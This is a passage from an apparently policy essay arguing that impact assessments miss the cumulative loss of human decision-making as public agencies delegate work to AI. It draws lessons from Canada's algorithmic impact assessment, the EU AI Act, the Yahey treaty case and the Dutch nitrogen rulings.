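| Impact | 52 | 28 | Use of judgement, long-lasting effects on income |
| Data | 55 | 33 | Medical and income records from several sources |
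| Total | 169 | 91 | |

The total is about 54% of the available points. Scores up to 25% put a system in Level I, scores from 26% to 50% in Level II, scores from 51% to 75% in Level III, and higher scores in Level IV. The benefits software is therefore in Level III, unless the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, in which case the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction, but one more point would lower its risk score from 91 to about 77, or 46%, and move the software down to Level II.

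The duties depend on the system's level. Before the June 2025 amendments, a department with a Level I system had to do little more than publish a general explanation of common results. At Level II, it also had to get at least one expert's review of the system, study the effects on different groups, tell applicants about the automation and give reasons with each refusal. Level III added staff training courses, backup plans, approval by the department's most senior official and a human to make every final decision. Level IV required at least two expert reviewers and the Treasury Board's approval. The requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter at higher levels.

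At Level III, then, the benefits software could not approve even the clearest case by itself, though it could at Level II. The department might earn the extra mitigation point by publishing a procedure for dealing with outdated data, which is useful but a poor substitute for having a person decide the claim.

Many real systems have low scores. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* assigned Level I to a tool that helps staff manage employment insurance recalculations, so the department was not required to seek peer review or notify claimants.

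Canada's directive is nevertheless stronger than NEPA in one respect. NEPA imposes only a procedural duty, whereas a high score under the Canadian directive prevents a department from leaving the final decision to a machine. The directive's weakness is that the department scores its own system. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board chooses the penalty for any breach.

### What Canada has published

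In *AI Governance on the Ground*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, Kaye (2024) found that Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that quality had improved since 2019 but still varied. IT departments had often handled the early assessments, and he suggested that technical experts with no background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped for the work. Agencies did not have to work with his team, but he thought their assessments were better when they did.

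Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025, giving a fuller picture of the government's AI (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 organisations. They counted the entries by features such as user, developer and stage of development, and coded the descriptions by hand using a framework that separates the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the staff who use it.

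They found that government employees were the intended users of about 86% of the systems. About 44% were in development and 39% were in operation. Departments had built 43% themselves and bought 38% from outside suppliers, including 46 systems from Microsoft. According to the entries, only 21% of the systems used personal information, but another 24% of entries did not specify what data the system used.

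The descriptions were mostly about efficiency and technical capability. Few explained how departments trained staff, what kinds of mistakes the software made, or what officers did with its output. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search system ranks possible matches and flags high-risk travellers, but its entry does not make clear whether officers must act on a flag. Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, visa-processing software that immigration officials use and lawyers have criticised, but did not find it under that name.

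The researchers studied the register but did not inspect the systems themselves. Their coding relies on their own interpretation, and they did not measure how often separate coders agreed. But their central point doesn't depend on fine distinctions between codes. A reader of the register can learn that a department has a tool that helps with claims, but not how much of the work officers still do.

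Few of the entries had a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier database of 303 automated government tools, only 4% of which had a publicly available government assessment. These figures show that the published assessments leave out most of the government's AI, but not how many departments broke the directive, because many systems fall outside it or are still in development. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested linking each entry to its assessment where one exists, which would at least make the gaps easy to see. Between January and March 2026, the government asked the public to suggest improvements, and it planned to report the responses that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

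### Europe's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a similar duty. Certain deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a "high-risk" system. The duty covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services, except for systems that help to run critical infrastructure. It also covers banks and other firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

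The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It then identifies the specific risks to those people, explains how staff will supervise the system, and sets out what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but Article 27 does not give that authority the power to approve or refuse the system. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, where entries for uses such as policing and migration are closed to the public.

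The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed it to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works. An earlier draft from the European Parliament would have required more, including an assessment of environmental harm and the involvement of people who represent the affected groups. Negotiators left both out of the final duty.

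The Act's definition of high risk also leaves a gap for gradual change. AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits is normally high-risk. But a system that doesn't profile people is excluded if it poses no significant risk of harm and only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exception resembles a de minimis exemption. An office could introduce one tool to sort documents, another to check forms and another to prepare case files, and never have to assess the three together.

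Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. This avoids repeated paperwork if the tenth system creates the same risks as the first. But the tenth may then receive less attention than the first, whereas a cumulative assessment would usually give it more.

### Counting other systems

Neither Canada's questionnaire nor Article 27 requires anyone to consider the combined effect of a new system and those already in use. Canadian teams must report whether their system will "interface with other IT systems", but that question is about connections between computers. AI Now wanted agencies to list their existing systems, which would provide a starting point for estimating their combined effect, but it still planned to have each system assessed separately.

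A 2022 proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, does require project teams to consider whether their system could contribute to wider harm in combination with other systems that have similar effects. The Institute prepared the proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems*, for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. Teams consider this combined harm in a preliminary risk analysis, then consult affected people, assess the system's effects in more detail and assemble evidence that they have dealt with them. The interests they must examine include democracy and the rule of law.

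This is close to the old American definition of a cumulative impact, and it has a similar practical problem. A team that builds a chatbot for one housing office probably doesn't know how many other offices have bought chatbots, or what their staff have stopped doing as a result. Without a register of such things, the team can only guess. The proposal also sets no limit on the combined effect. In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted a non-binding assessment method that grew out of this work.

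### Whether organisations can assess themselves

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, doubts that firms will assess themselves as lawmakers hope. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argues that rules requiring these assessments are meant to make developers think about social harm early enough to prevent it, and to produce records from which lawmakers can learn. Both aims depend on the firms, because outsiders usually can't tell which designs the engineers considered or why they rejected them. But a firm's lawyers want to avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit, and its engineers tend to reduce social problems to what they already know how to test, so the firm can complete every form without changing the product.

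Selbst still sees value in assessments. Even if they prevent little harm at first, lawmakers can learn from the records how firms build these systems, and the people who do the assessments may gradually adopt better habits. Governments can also insist on access when they are the customer. Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software for automated decisions to keep the right to test it and to let outside auditors examine it. A regulator has no such contract with a private employer that replaces its own staff.

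There is some Canadian evidence that records are valuable. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, had criticised the assessment process and had little success in obtaining the analyses behind it. The immigration department then published one for a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. Kaye reports that Tao and other lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. The disclosure gave them something specific to investigate, although Tao described such publication as "unheard of".

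Even a cooperative organisation may measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues distinguish the harms people suffer from impacts, which are categories that experts and institutions create to measure those harms and hold someone responsible. The categories can fail to reflect the harms, especially if the organisations under review have more say over the categories than the people who live with the results.

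Public Services and Procurement Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant is an example of this drift. The assistant is for staff who handle a backlog of federal pay problems. The department rated its likely effect on health and well-being as moderate and explained that it would make the work less stressful and more satisfying. This expected benefit added two points to the risk score.

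The same department rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact", even though the assistant was meant to help settle pay cases that were more than a year old. It also gave a score of zero for major effects on staff. In early use, the assistant had cut the time staff spent on a case by an average of 22%, and it was taking over some of the work of finding the rules and comparing them with the file. A score of zero is defensible for one prototype, but it would be harder to defend for a whole pay office after ten similar projects.

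Metcalf and colleagues want governments to keep using assessments but to let affected people help decide what assessors measure. Defenders of a simple score can reply that every measure leaves something out, and that a department with hundreds of projects needs a way to choose which to examine closely. The pay assessment partly supports both sides. Its categories are crude, but the department published its reasons, so an outsider can see where the score went wrong.

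### Two hundred small assessments

Even a completely honest assessment with excellent measures could miss cumulative harm. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office belongs to the Canadian federal government and uses a new system for each of its 200 delegations. As before, each delegation removes 0.5% of the decisions people still make.

Some of the delegations fall outside the directive because the software only applies a fixed formula or a legal age limit. If there are 60 of these, the office must assess the other 140. Each of these systems handles a small share of the clients, so the team chooses the lowest band, 0 to 25%. The team can also truthfully answer that the project will have no major effect on the number or roles of staff. If each system scores 60 points out of 169, or about 36%, it lands in Level II. Under the duties described above, the software may then decide cases by itself,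 and no senior official has to approve the software.

The last of the 140 systems gets the same score as the first, because none of the answers depends on how many systems are already running. Although the office completes every assessment correctly, pays for 140 expert reviews and publishes them all, people end up making only about 37% of the original decisions.

Other answers become less reliable as the number of systems grows. Teams have to report whether a non-automated alternative is available if the system fails for a long time. Teams could name the same six experienced caseworkers in all 140 answers. Each answer would be reasonable in isolation, but the six could not replace all the systems at once, and after twenty years some would have retired. Teams also compare a new system's expected performance with the programme's current performance, so the baseline moves with every delegation,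 and nobody has to consider the office as it was before the first one.

The outcome would be somewhat different if the office expanded a single system 200 times. It would have to update the assessment whenever it used the system for a new group of clients or a new service. The share of clients affected would move into higher bands, and at some point the team could no longer deny a major effect on staff. The same loss of human decisions looks smaller when the office spreads it over many products. NEPA lawyers would recognise this as segmentation, but it can happen without any intent to evade the rules, since different managers may buy different tools in different years.

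An extra question could fix part of the problem by requiring each team to state what share of the programme's decisions people made in a fixed starting year, what share they make now, and what share they would make after the new system went live. The federal register could hold the running total, including delegations too small or routine for a full assessment. If a human share below half automatically put the next system in Level IV, the 139th delegation would go to the Treasury Board for approval.

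Canada already has most of what it would need to limit the cumulative loss of human control. The Treasury Board can refuse a Level IV system, and its Secretariat, which runs both the questionnaire and the register, could see the total. But the government would first have to decide how much human control to keep, and neither the questionnaire nor the register contains such a limit. A threshold of half is easy to calculate, but a claimant might care much more about whether a person still hears appeals.

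## The Canadian treaty case over accumulated industrial permits

The law can limit accumulated harm long before anyone quantifies the limit. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the province had breached a treaty with an Indigenous people by approving one industrial project after another. She did not identify any single permit as the breach. Earlier cases of this kind had concerned a single project or regulation, so this was the first to consider whether the combined effect of many had breached a treaty right.

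### A promise about hunting

The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, brought the case. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, a year after the Crown (the Canadian state) first signed it with Cree, Beaver and Chipewyan leaders. The treaty lets them hunt, trap and fish, except on land that the government has "taken up" for settlement, mining, logging, trading or other purposes. The Crown's negotiators also promised orally that people would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, and governments must justify infringing them.

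The treaty does not state how much land the government may take up. Blueberry's claim area covered about 38,000 square kilometres, a little less than Switzerland, and part of it lies over the Montney, a large shale gas field. Gas companies had built well pads, pipelines and roads there and cleared long strips, called seismic lines, to survey the rock. Loggers, farmers, miners and dam builders used the same land. In the late 1990s the province zoned the core of the territory for intensive development.

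### Maps, caribou and memory

Ecotrust Canada mapped the territory for a 2016 atlas, almost entirely from the province's own data. Roads, pipelines, farms, logged areas and other industrial features covered about 13% of the claim area, but 73% of the area lay within 250 metres of an industrial feature, and 84% within 500 metres. These shares are much higher because even a small site has a large area around it. A square one-hectare well pad, alone in a forest, puts about 31 hectares within 250 metres of industry and about 100 hectares within 500 metres. A newer dataset, developed by the province with Blueberry and other First Nations, put the 2018 shares at 85% within 250 metres and 91% within 500 metres. Part of that rise may have come from counting more things, such as trails and recreation sites.

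The province's lawyers objected that the atlas included projects that companies had permission to build but might not have built. They also argued that people can still hunt near a pipeline or in a clearcut. The result also depended on the size of the grid squares. Brian Klinkenberg, an expert for Blueberry, divided the area into five-kilometre squares and found oil and gas features in 91% of them. Ann Blyth, an expert for the province, used smaller squares and found such features in 56%. She agreed in court that both figures were correct. Burke accepted the maps, partly because the province used the same data to manage the land. But being near a road doesn't prove that anyone has lost the ability to hunt, so she also needed evidence about animals and people.

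The Chinchaga caribou herd had an estimated 483 animals in 2004 and 250 in 2010. A 2016 survey found 194, counting only the animals observers saw. Federal scientists give a herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself if no more than 35% of its range is disturbed. Scott McNay, a wildlife ecologist, calculated that industry had disturbed about 93% of the herd's range inside the claim area. The province blamed wolves. McNay agreed that wolves were the immediate cause, but said that industry helps them. Young plants on cleared land attract moose and deer, which feed more wolves, and roads and seismic lines make the caribou easier to reach. Burke found that human disturbance had largely caused or contributed to the caribou's decline. Moose had also declined on average, though not in every district. She acknowledged that the evidence on marten and fisher, two small furbearing animals, was thin.

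Blueberry members aged 15 to 74 testified about what had changed. Raymond Appaw, born in 1960, recalled that a large family used to eat ten moose a year and now had to manage with two. He had hunted in 2017, 2018 and 2019 without getting a moose. Jerald Davis, born in 1945, described creeks he could no longer drink from and gates with signs warning of poison gas.

Besides the elders' memories, which can exaggerate, the court had Hugh Brody's study of the community's economy from around 1980. Brody found that members earned nearly three times as much from guiding, hunting, furs and handicrafts as from wages and government payments. Hunting and trapping gave them about one and a half pounds of good meat per person per day. The study and the elders' testimony kept the court from treating an already altered landscape as the original one. Brody also explained that hunters need a fairly stable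 landscape because they find game by knowing where animals have been in each season, and that knowledge loses its value when the forest disappears.

### How much loss breaks the promise

The province relied on *Mikisew*, a 2005 Supreme Court of Canada decision about a winter road, in which the judges wrote that a First Nation could sue if "no meaningful right to hunt" remained over its traditional territories. The province's lawyers therefore compiled a long list of recent occasions when Blueberry members had hunted, fished, camped or picked berries. When the chief said that 80% of his family's trapline no longer offered peaceful enjoyment, the lawyers replied that the other 20% still did.

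Burke asked whether industry had "significantly or meaningfully diminished" the rights within the way of life to which they belonged, and concluded that it had. She rejected a test that would make people wait until their right had vanished, because a court could then do little for them. She also didn't accept continued hunting as proof that the right was intact, because members were travelling farther for fewer animals, and their persistence showed how much the right mattered to them. But she couldn't treat every interference as a breach, because the treaty allows the government to take up land.

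To be workable, the test also needed an area to measure and a baseline. *Mikisew* had already settled the area. Lawyers in that case had compared 23 square kilometres of road corridor with the 840,000 covered by Treaty 8, and the judges told them to look at the community's own territory. The baseline was the way of life, so the landscape did not have to stay as it was in 1900. Brody testified that the Dane-zaa, the people he had studied, were already using guns, metal knives and trade goods by then. A community can adopt trucks and take paid jobs and still live partly by hunting, so a limit of this kind allows a great deal of change.

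The test is also vague. A company that applied for a permit in 2010 could not have calculated whether its well would take development too far, and Burke found that the tipping point had passed but did not say when. A numerical limit, such as the Dutch limits on nitrogen, would have given earlier warning. The province could have set one, and its failure to do so became part of the case against it.

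### An analysis with no one to receive it

A gas company needed the right to the underground resource from the Ministry of Energy and Mines, then a permit for surface work from the Oil and Gas Commission. Burke found that officials at each agency believed the other was doing more to consider treaty rights and cumulative effects than it was. Companies expanded projects in stages, and the Commission consulted Blueberry most thoroughly about the first stage, often without explaining how large the project might become. Permit applications arrived at a "staggering rate", and the agencies answered complaints with template letters that referred Blueberry to other offices.

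The Forest Practices Board, a public watchdog, had already warned that an analyst could study the combined effects in a region but would have "no one to tell", because no official had the job of acting on the result. The province began work on a cumulative effects framework around 2010 and approved one in 2016, but it set no thresholds and created no new legal duties. By the summer of 2020, officials had finished one of the planned assessments, for grizzly bears.

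Maegen Giltrow writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* (2022) that Blueberry had been warning the government for more than 20 years. She represented Blueberry, so she is not a neutral source, but Burke also found that the province had known of these concerns for at least a decade. From 2006 to 2013, the community received over $18 million under resource development agreements. Blueberry ended the agreements in 2013, apparently in large part because the province would not deal with cumulative effects.

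### The ruling and the 2023 agreement

Burke declared that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative damage, and that it had taken up so much land that Blueberry could no longer meaningfully exercise its rights in the claim area. She also declared that the province could not keep authorising activities that breached the treaty, and that both sides had to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. She suspended the ban on further breaches for six months to give them time to negotiate. She did not grant an injunction, because a declaration lets a government choose how to comply.

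The third declaration gave Blueberry most of its bargaining power. In slides from its *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop*, the BC Energy Regulator told companies that the declarations prevented further resource activities in about 4% of British Columbia unless they were justified. As a precedent, though, the ruling has two weaknesses. The province did not try to justify the infringement, so Burke never had to weigh the gas revenue against the lost hunting. The province also chose not to appeal, so no higher court has reviewed her test in this case.

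The two sides first made an interim deal, which included $35 million for healing the land and a way forward for projects that had permits but had not started (Government of British Columbia, *Initial agreement between Blueberry River First Nations and the Province of BC*). They announced a fuller agreement on 18 January 2023. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Watch the Province and Blueberry River First Nations reach an agreement*, the new agreement limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares while the parties work out detailed plans, and aims to cut such disturbance by about half from the years before the ruling. Some areas get permanent protection from new development, and companies should build on already developed land where possible. That rule may matter as much as the cap, because a hectare cleared beside an existing road brings far less new land within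 250 metres of industry than a hectare cleared in untouched forest.

The agreement also reduces logging in the Fort St. John area by about 350,000 cubic metres a year and compensates the affected companies. It gave the parties 15 months to finish a first set of plans for the most valuable areas and three years for several plans that cover whole watersheds. Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC's changing regulatory landscape* lists a $200 million restoration fund, an $87.5 million payment to Blueberry and a plan to share oil and gas revenue. Companies can deduct restoration spending from the royalties they owe, according to Fasken's *BC agreement with Blueberry River and other nations reopen land to development* (2023).

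Oil companies and business groups welcomed the agreement in statements that the province published with its own announcement, though some were cautious. The main oil and gas association was still trying to understand the details, and the forest industry council was waiting for more. The province published the text of the agreement seven weeks later. Neighbouring First Nations had a different stake, because they hold the same treaty rights and share the territory. A cap in Blueberry's claim area affects land they also use, and could push drilling towards them. Within two days of the announcement, the province had reached terms with four of the seven other Treaty 8 Nations in British Columbia.

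An earlier negotiated limit had already broken down. In 2018 Blueberry and the province agreed that companies disturbing land in certain critical areas would have to restore four times as much land as they disturbed, but they then disagreed about whether this rule covered the area around Blueberry's reserves. Dispute resolution failed, and in June 2019 the ministry and the Commission withdrew, though the Commission kept applying the rule in the undisputed areas. The 2023 agreement is backed by a court declaration, which should make withdrawal harder. But it left companies and First Nations to divide up a small cap and settle the plans later, and both tasks could easily cause similar disputes. MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement* presents the deal as a model for settling other cumulative claims without a trial, though any First Nation that follows it will negotiate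 from a stronger position because Blueberry went to trial first.

### A right to human control

The ruling limits small permits without requiring anyone to prove that a particular one caused the damage. The law protects people's capacity to live by hunting, and the government has to stop approving projects before they lose the meaningful use of that capacity. A similar rule for AI would protect people's capacity to govern their own institutions, even if each delegation to AI looked harmless.

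No treaty like Treaty 8 protects human control. The closest existing right is perhaps the one in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that lets citizens take part in public affairs directly or through representatives they choose. A judge could follow Burke and ask whether voting still influences what the government does, instead of whether elections still take place. The government's lawyers would answer that citizens still vote, just as the province answered that Blueberry members still hunted. But Burke was enforcing a specific promise to a specific people, with decades of case law behind it. A judge would have to be much bolder to find that a general right to participate guarantees a minimum level of human decision-making.

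European data protection law gives people a narrower right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machines. It protects one person from one decision, so an office could respect it in every case while its staff slowly lost the ability to disagree with the software. A new statute could protect against that loss more reliably. It could require, for example, that people remain able to understand, correct and, if necessary, run every public programme that uses AI.

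Blueberry could also sue the province without showing which company had driven away the moose, because the province had authorised the projects and owed the duty. This avoids the problem of many hands, but only where one body gives permission. The same kind of claim would suit a ministry that delegates its own decisions to AI. But a private firm needs no permit to replace its accountants with software, and people need none to get their news and company from a chatbot. A claim like Blueberry's would therefore miss much of the economic and cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless judges also held the state responsible for failing to restrain private actors.

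Finding a claimant would be harder. Blueberry is an organised community with a collective right and a lands department that read the permit applications. Citizens in general have no such organisation, and each has lost too little to sue, as Smuha observed of societal harm. A statute could let an ombudsman, a union or a group of benefit claimants sue on everyone's behalf. It would also have to address the cost of suing. The Yahey trial ran from May 2019 to November 2020. During it, the court ruled that Indigenous peoples suing the government over such rights need not pay it daily hearing fees, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Yahey v British Columbia, 2020 BCSC 278*.

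The evidence could follow the same pattern as Blueberry's. Suppose software in the invented benefits office makes 130 of every 1,000 decisions and recommends an answer in another 600. The office can claim that people make 87% of the decisions, while a critic can claim that software influences 73%. Both claims are correct, as both grids were. An official who reads a recommendation may still decide freely, so a court would also want to know how often officials reject recommendations, whether they have time to read the file, and whether they could manage for a month without the software. Caseworkers could describe how the job had changed. A list of times when officials overruled the software would not settle the matter, just as the province's list of hunting trips did not.

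Much of this evidence would have to come from the government. In *Information* (2025), Nelson argues that laws on cumulative harm should require people to produce and share data. The Blueberry River First Nations could use the province's maps of wells and logging, but Canada's AI register would not give a claimant a comparable record of the work people still do.

If the claimant won, the court would have to decide what restoration meant. Nelson (2025), in *Regulatory Intervention*, distinguishes restoring what people have damaged from reducing new harm, offsetting it, and helping those affected to cope. In California, for instance, public money can pay for a deeper well when a household's well runs dry, which lets farmers keep pumping the groundwater. Payments to people who lose their jobs or influence to AI would work in much the same way, since they could improve those people's lives while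 the delegations continued. Offsets would also fit badly, because regaining control of four decisions about stationery doesn't make up for losing control of one appeal.

Restoration would mean giving important decisions back to people who can make them. A court could start by barring further delegations until the ministry showed that its staff could still run the programme, much as Burke's third declaration barred further breaches. Rebuilding lost skills would take longer. Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC* gives June 2025 as the target for restoring the land under the 2023 agreement, but an old forest needs far more than two years to grow back. New caseworkers learn partly by watching experienced ones, much as Davis's children learned to hunt from him. An office that wanted to be able to restore human decisions later would need some experienced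 staff to go on deciding real cases, even if the software was faster.

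## The Dutch nitrogen limits

The Netherlands had the numerical limits that British Columbia lacked. Ecologists had calculated how much nitrogen each type of protected habitat could take, and officials had software to estimate how much a new barn or road would add to a particular hectare. EU law forbade them to approve a project unless they were certain it would not harm a protected site. But the government kept approving new sources of nitrogen near reserves that already had too much. When judges stopped this in 2019, farm expansions, housing and road building stalled across the country.

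### Too much food for a bog

Livestock manure gives off ammonia, and engines and factories give off nitrogen oxides. The wind carries these gases until they settle on the ground or rain washes them out of the air, and the nitrogen that lands this way is called deposition. It fertilises the soil, which harms bogs and heaths because their plants live on poor soil and lose out to grasses and brambles once it gets richer. Deposition also makes the soil more acidic, and rain then washes out calcium, which snails need for their shells and birds for their eggs.

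A habitat's critical deposition value is the yearly amount above which nitrogen may significantly damage its quality. Dutch officials measure it in moles of nitrogen per hectare. For an active raised bog, it is 500 moles, or 7 kilograms. Exceeding the value only creates a risk of damage, so a bog that gets 600 moles won't die that year. But nitrogen builds up in the soil, and after decades of overload, deposition may have to stay below the critical value for a while before the bog can recover.

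Before the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Cooperatie Mobilisation for the Environment and Vereniging Leefmilieu*, Advocate General Juliane Kokott gave the judges an independent opinion (Kokott, 2018). She reported that nitrogen overloaded 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas. Agriculture was the main source.

### The in-combination rule

Article 6(3) of the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive covers every project that could significantly harm a protected site, whether by itself or "in combination with other plans or projects". The authorities must assess the project's effects on the site, and may approve it only if they are sure beyond reasonable scientific doubt, at the time they decide, that it will not damage the site's integrity.

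This is a substantive limit, unlike NEPA's duty to study and publish. The authority must refuse a project that fails the test, unless the project serves an overriding public interest, has no alternative and comes with compensation for nature. Article 6(2) also requires governments to keep protected sites from deteriorating. The law firm Houthoff explains that governments have some choice in how they do this.

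A farmer therefore can't defend a new barn by pointing out that the neighbours emit more. If the neighbours' emissions have already brought the site to its nitrogen limit, even a small addition can fail the test.

### Room for new barns

From 1 July 2015 the Dutch government tried to apply this rule to the whole country at once, through a programme called the PAS. The programme aimed to restore the reserves and to let the economy grow. Officials analysed each site, and software called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a proposed project would deposit there and tracked how much room the site had left for more.

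Most of that room didn't exist yet, because the government expected deposition to fall and made half of the expected fall available for new activity. It calculated that cleaner barns, different feed and better ways of spreading manure would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but counted only 6.4 kilotonnes as a precaution. Permit authorities could hand out up to 60% of the room in the first three years. The programme also paid for work inside the reserves, such as raising water levels or mowing and removing the clippings, to help habitats withstand the nitrogen.

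Projects that added up to 1 mole of nitrogen per hectare a year needed no permit, though some owners had to report projects that added more than 0.05 moles. Projects above 1 mole needed a permit, which the authority could grant by citing the programme's own assessment and reserving part of the site's room for additional nitrogen. For a raised bog, 1 mole is 0.2% of the critical value.

Kokott welcomed the central account. Officials who assess projects separately can easily miss a source or contradict each other, and she thought no single farm could be judged without an overall evaluation. The PAS had a shared total, which the reviews of the Utah railway and the gas wells in Blueberry's territory lacked.

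### Fifty-one barns

The exemption could let nitrogen exceed a bog's critical value without any farmer breaking a rule. A hypothetical bog receives 480 moles of nitrogen a year, and its critical value is 500. Nearby farmers build barns that each add 0.4 moles, which is 0.08% of the critical value and less than half the amount that requires a permit. Fifty barns use up the remaining 20 moles, and the fifty-first pushes the bog over the limit.

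To limit this, the PAS automatically lowered the exemption threshold from 1 mole to 0.05 when only 5% of a site's room was left. On the invented bog, that happens after the forty-eighth barn, with 0.8 moles left, so the next barn needs a permit. The lower threshold slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it, because projects that add 0.04 moles still don't need a permit, and the twenty-first of those takes the bog over the limit.

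Most Dutch sites were in a worse position. Suppose the bog already receives 1,500 moles, and the government expects that to fall by 100 and lets new sources add 50 in advance. If the full fall happens, the bog ends up with 1,450 moles, still nearly three times its critical value. If deposition from existing sources falls by only 30, the programme leaves the bog with 1,520 moles, more than it received at the start.

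### Why the programme fell

Two environmental groups, Mobilisation for the Environment and Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged the system in court. Kokott advised the EU judges that cutting a kilogram of nitrogen elsewhere doesn't entitle a new farm to add a kilogram if the site is still overloaded. She also noted that the programme's designers had apparently thought that meeting the critical values was politically unfeasible, and had tried to balance benefits to nature against burdens on society, which Article 6(3) does not allow.

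In its judgment of 7 November 2018, the EU Court of Justice accepted that a country may assess total deposition in advance and exempt small contributions, provided its own judges are convinced that no reasonable scientific doubt remains. But the assessment could not rely on measures whose benefits were "not certain at the time", according to the extracts in Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*. The Court added that where a habitat is already in poor condition, authorities will have little scope to approve anything that could harm it further.

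The case then went back to the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court. Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019) dealt with six permits for farms in North Brabant that deposited nitrogen on two areas of recovering bog. On 29 May 2019 the judges found that the programme's assessment did not meet the European standard. According to the dairy magazine Melkvee's *Einduitspraak RvS maakt weiden en bemesten vergunningsplichtig*, the assessment had counted restoration work and future emission cuts without first establishing that they would help.

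The ruling also ended the exemptions, including those for grazing cattle and spreading manure, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019). The exemptions relied on the same assessment as the permits, so they had no legal basis once the judges rejected it. It is not clear that the thresholds were too high. Kokott had thought them scientifically plausible, and a German court had accepted additions of up to 3% of the critical value at heavily loaded sites, which for a raised bog would be 15 moles.

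### Stalled projects and angry farmers

Two weeks later, in the letter *Voortgang Natura 2000* (2019), the agriculture minister warned parliament of immediate and serious consequences for businesses, housing, infrastructure, flood safety and climate policy. The press reported that about 18,000 projects had stalled. In March 2020 the government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour, partly so that about 75,000 homes could be built within the nitrogen limits.

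On 1 October 2019, after a member of the governing coalition had proposed halving the country's livestock, farmers drove more than 2,000 tractors to The Hague in protest and caused over 1,000 kilometres of traffic jams. In June 2022 the government published a map of target emission cuts, which were as high as 95% in some places, and farmers blocked motorways and supermarket depots. In March 2023 the BoerBurgerBeweging, a farmers' party founded in 2019, came first in the provincial elections with about 19% of the vote. It then became the largest party in the Senate, with 16 of the 75 seats. In May 2023 the European Commission approved €1.47 billion for Dutch schemes that paid livestock farmers near reserves to close their farms voluntarily.

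In 2021 parliament also exempted the building phase of construction projects, because its emissions are small and temporary. The Council of State struck down the exemption in November 2022, in a case about a carbon storage project in Rotterdam, because the government had again relied on reductions it had not yet secured.

On 18 December 2024 the Council of State also ruled that firms could no longer change their operations without a new permit just because emissions stayed within what their old permit allowed. Many old permits allowed more than their holders emitted, so a firm could use the spare allowance and increase actual deposition without review. The ruling also applied to changes made since 2020, though it gave firms until 2030 to obtain permits for them. On 22 January 2025 a court in The Hague, ruling for Greenpeace, ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive area below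 its critical values by the end of 2030 or pay €10 million.

### The three grains of rice

Under rules in place since 2019, a project can need a permit if it adds as little as 0.005 moles of nitrogen per hectare a year, which is 0.07 grams, or about three grains of rice. Builders and farmers object that nobody could measure so little in the field, and that such a fine calculation implies false precision. In 2020 a government-appointed committee led by the scientist Leen Hordijk largely agreed, finding the Dutch models good enough for national estimates but unsuitable for the hectare-by-hectare calculations that permits depend on.

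Environmental groups can reply that the total amount of nitrogen is much more certain than each source's contribution. Measuring stations can show that a region has too much nitrogen even if no one can model how much each barn added to each hectare. If the authorities ignore every contribution too small to trace, they could ignore most of the excess. Some of a project's nitrogen lands more than 25 kilometres away, but AERIUS calculations have excluded it since 2022 because the estimates become too uncertain at that distance.

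Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. The model's imprecision is a good reason not to refuse a permit for one house over a tiny amount of nitrogen, but it doesn't show that ten thousand houses do no harm. An exemption based on imprecision therefore needs a separate limit on the total nitrogen from the projects it exempts.

Farmers also complain of unfairness. About 2,500 farmers and other business owners had reported small projects under the PAS, as the government had told them to. After the ruling, they were operating without a permit they had never been asked to get. Neighbours who had expanded years earlier kept their permits, although their farms caused much more of the overload.

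### The position in late 2026

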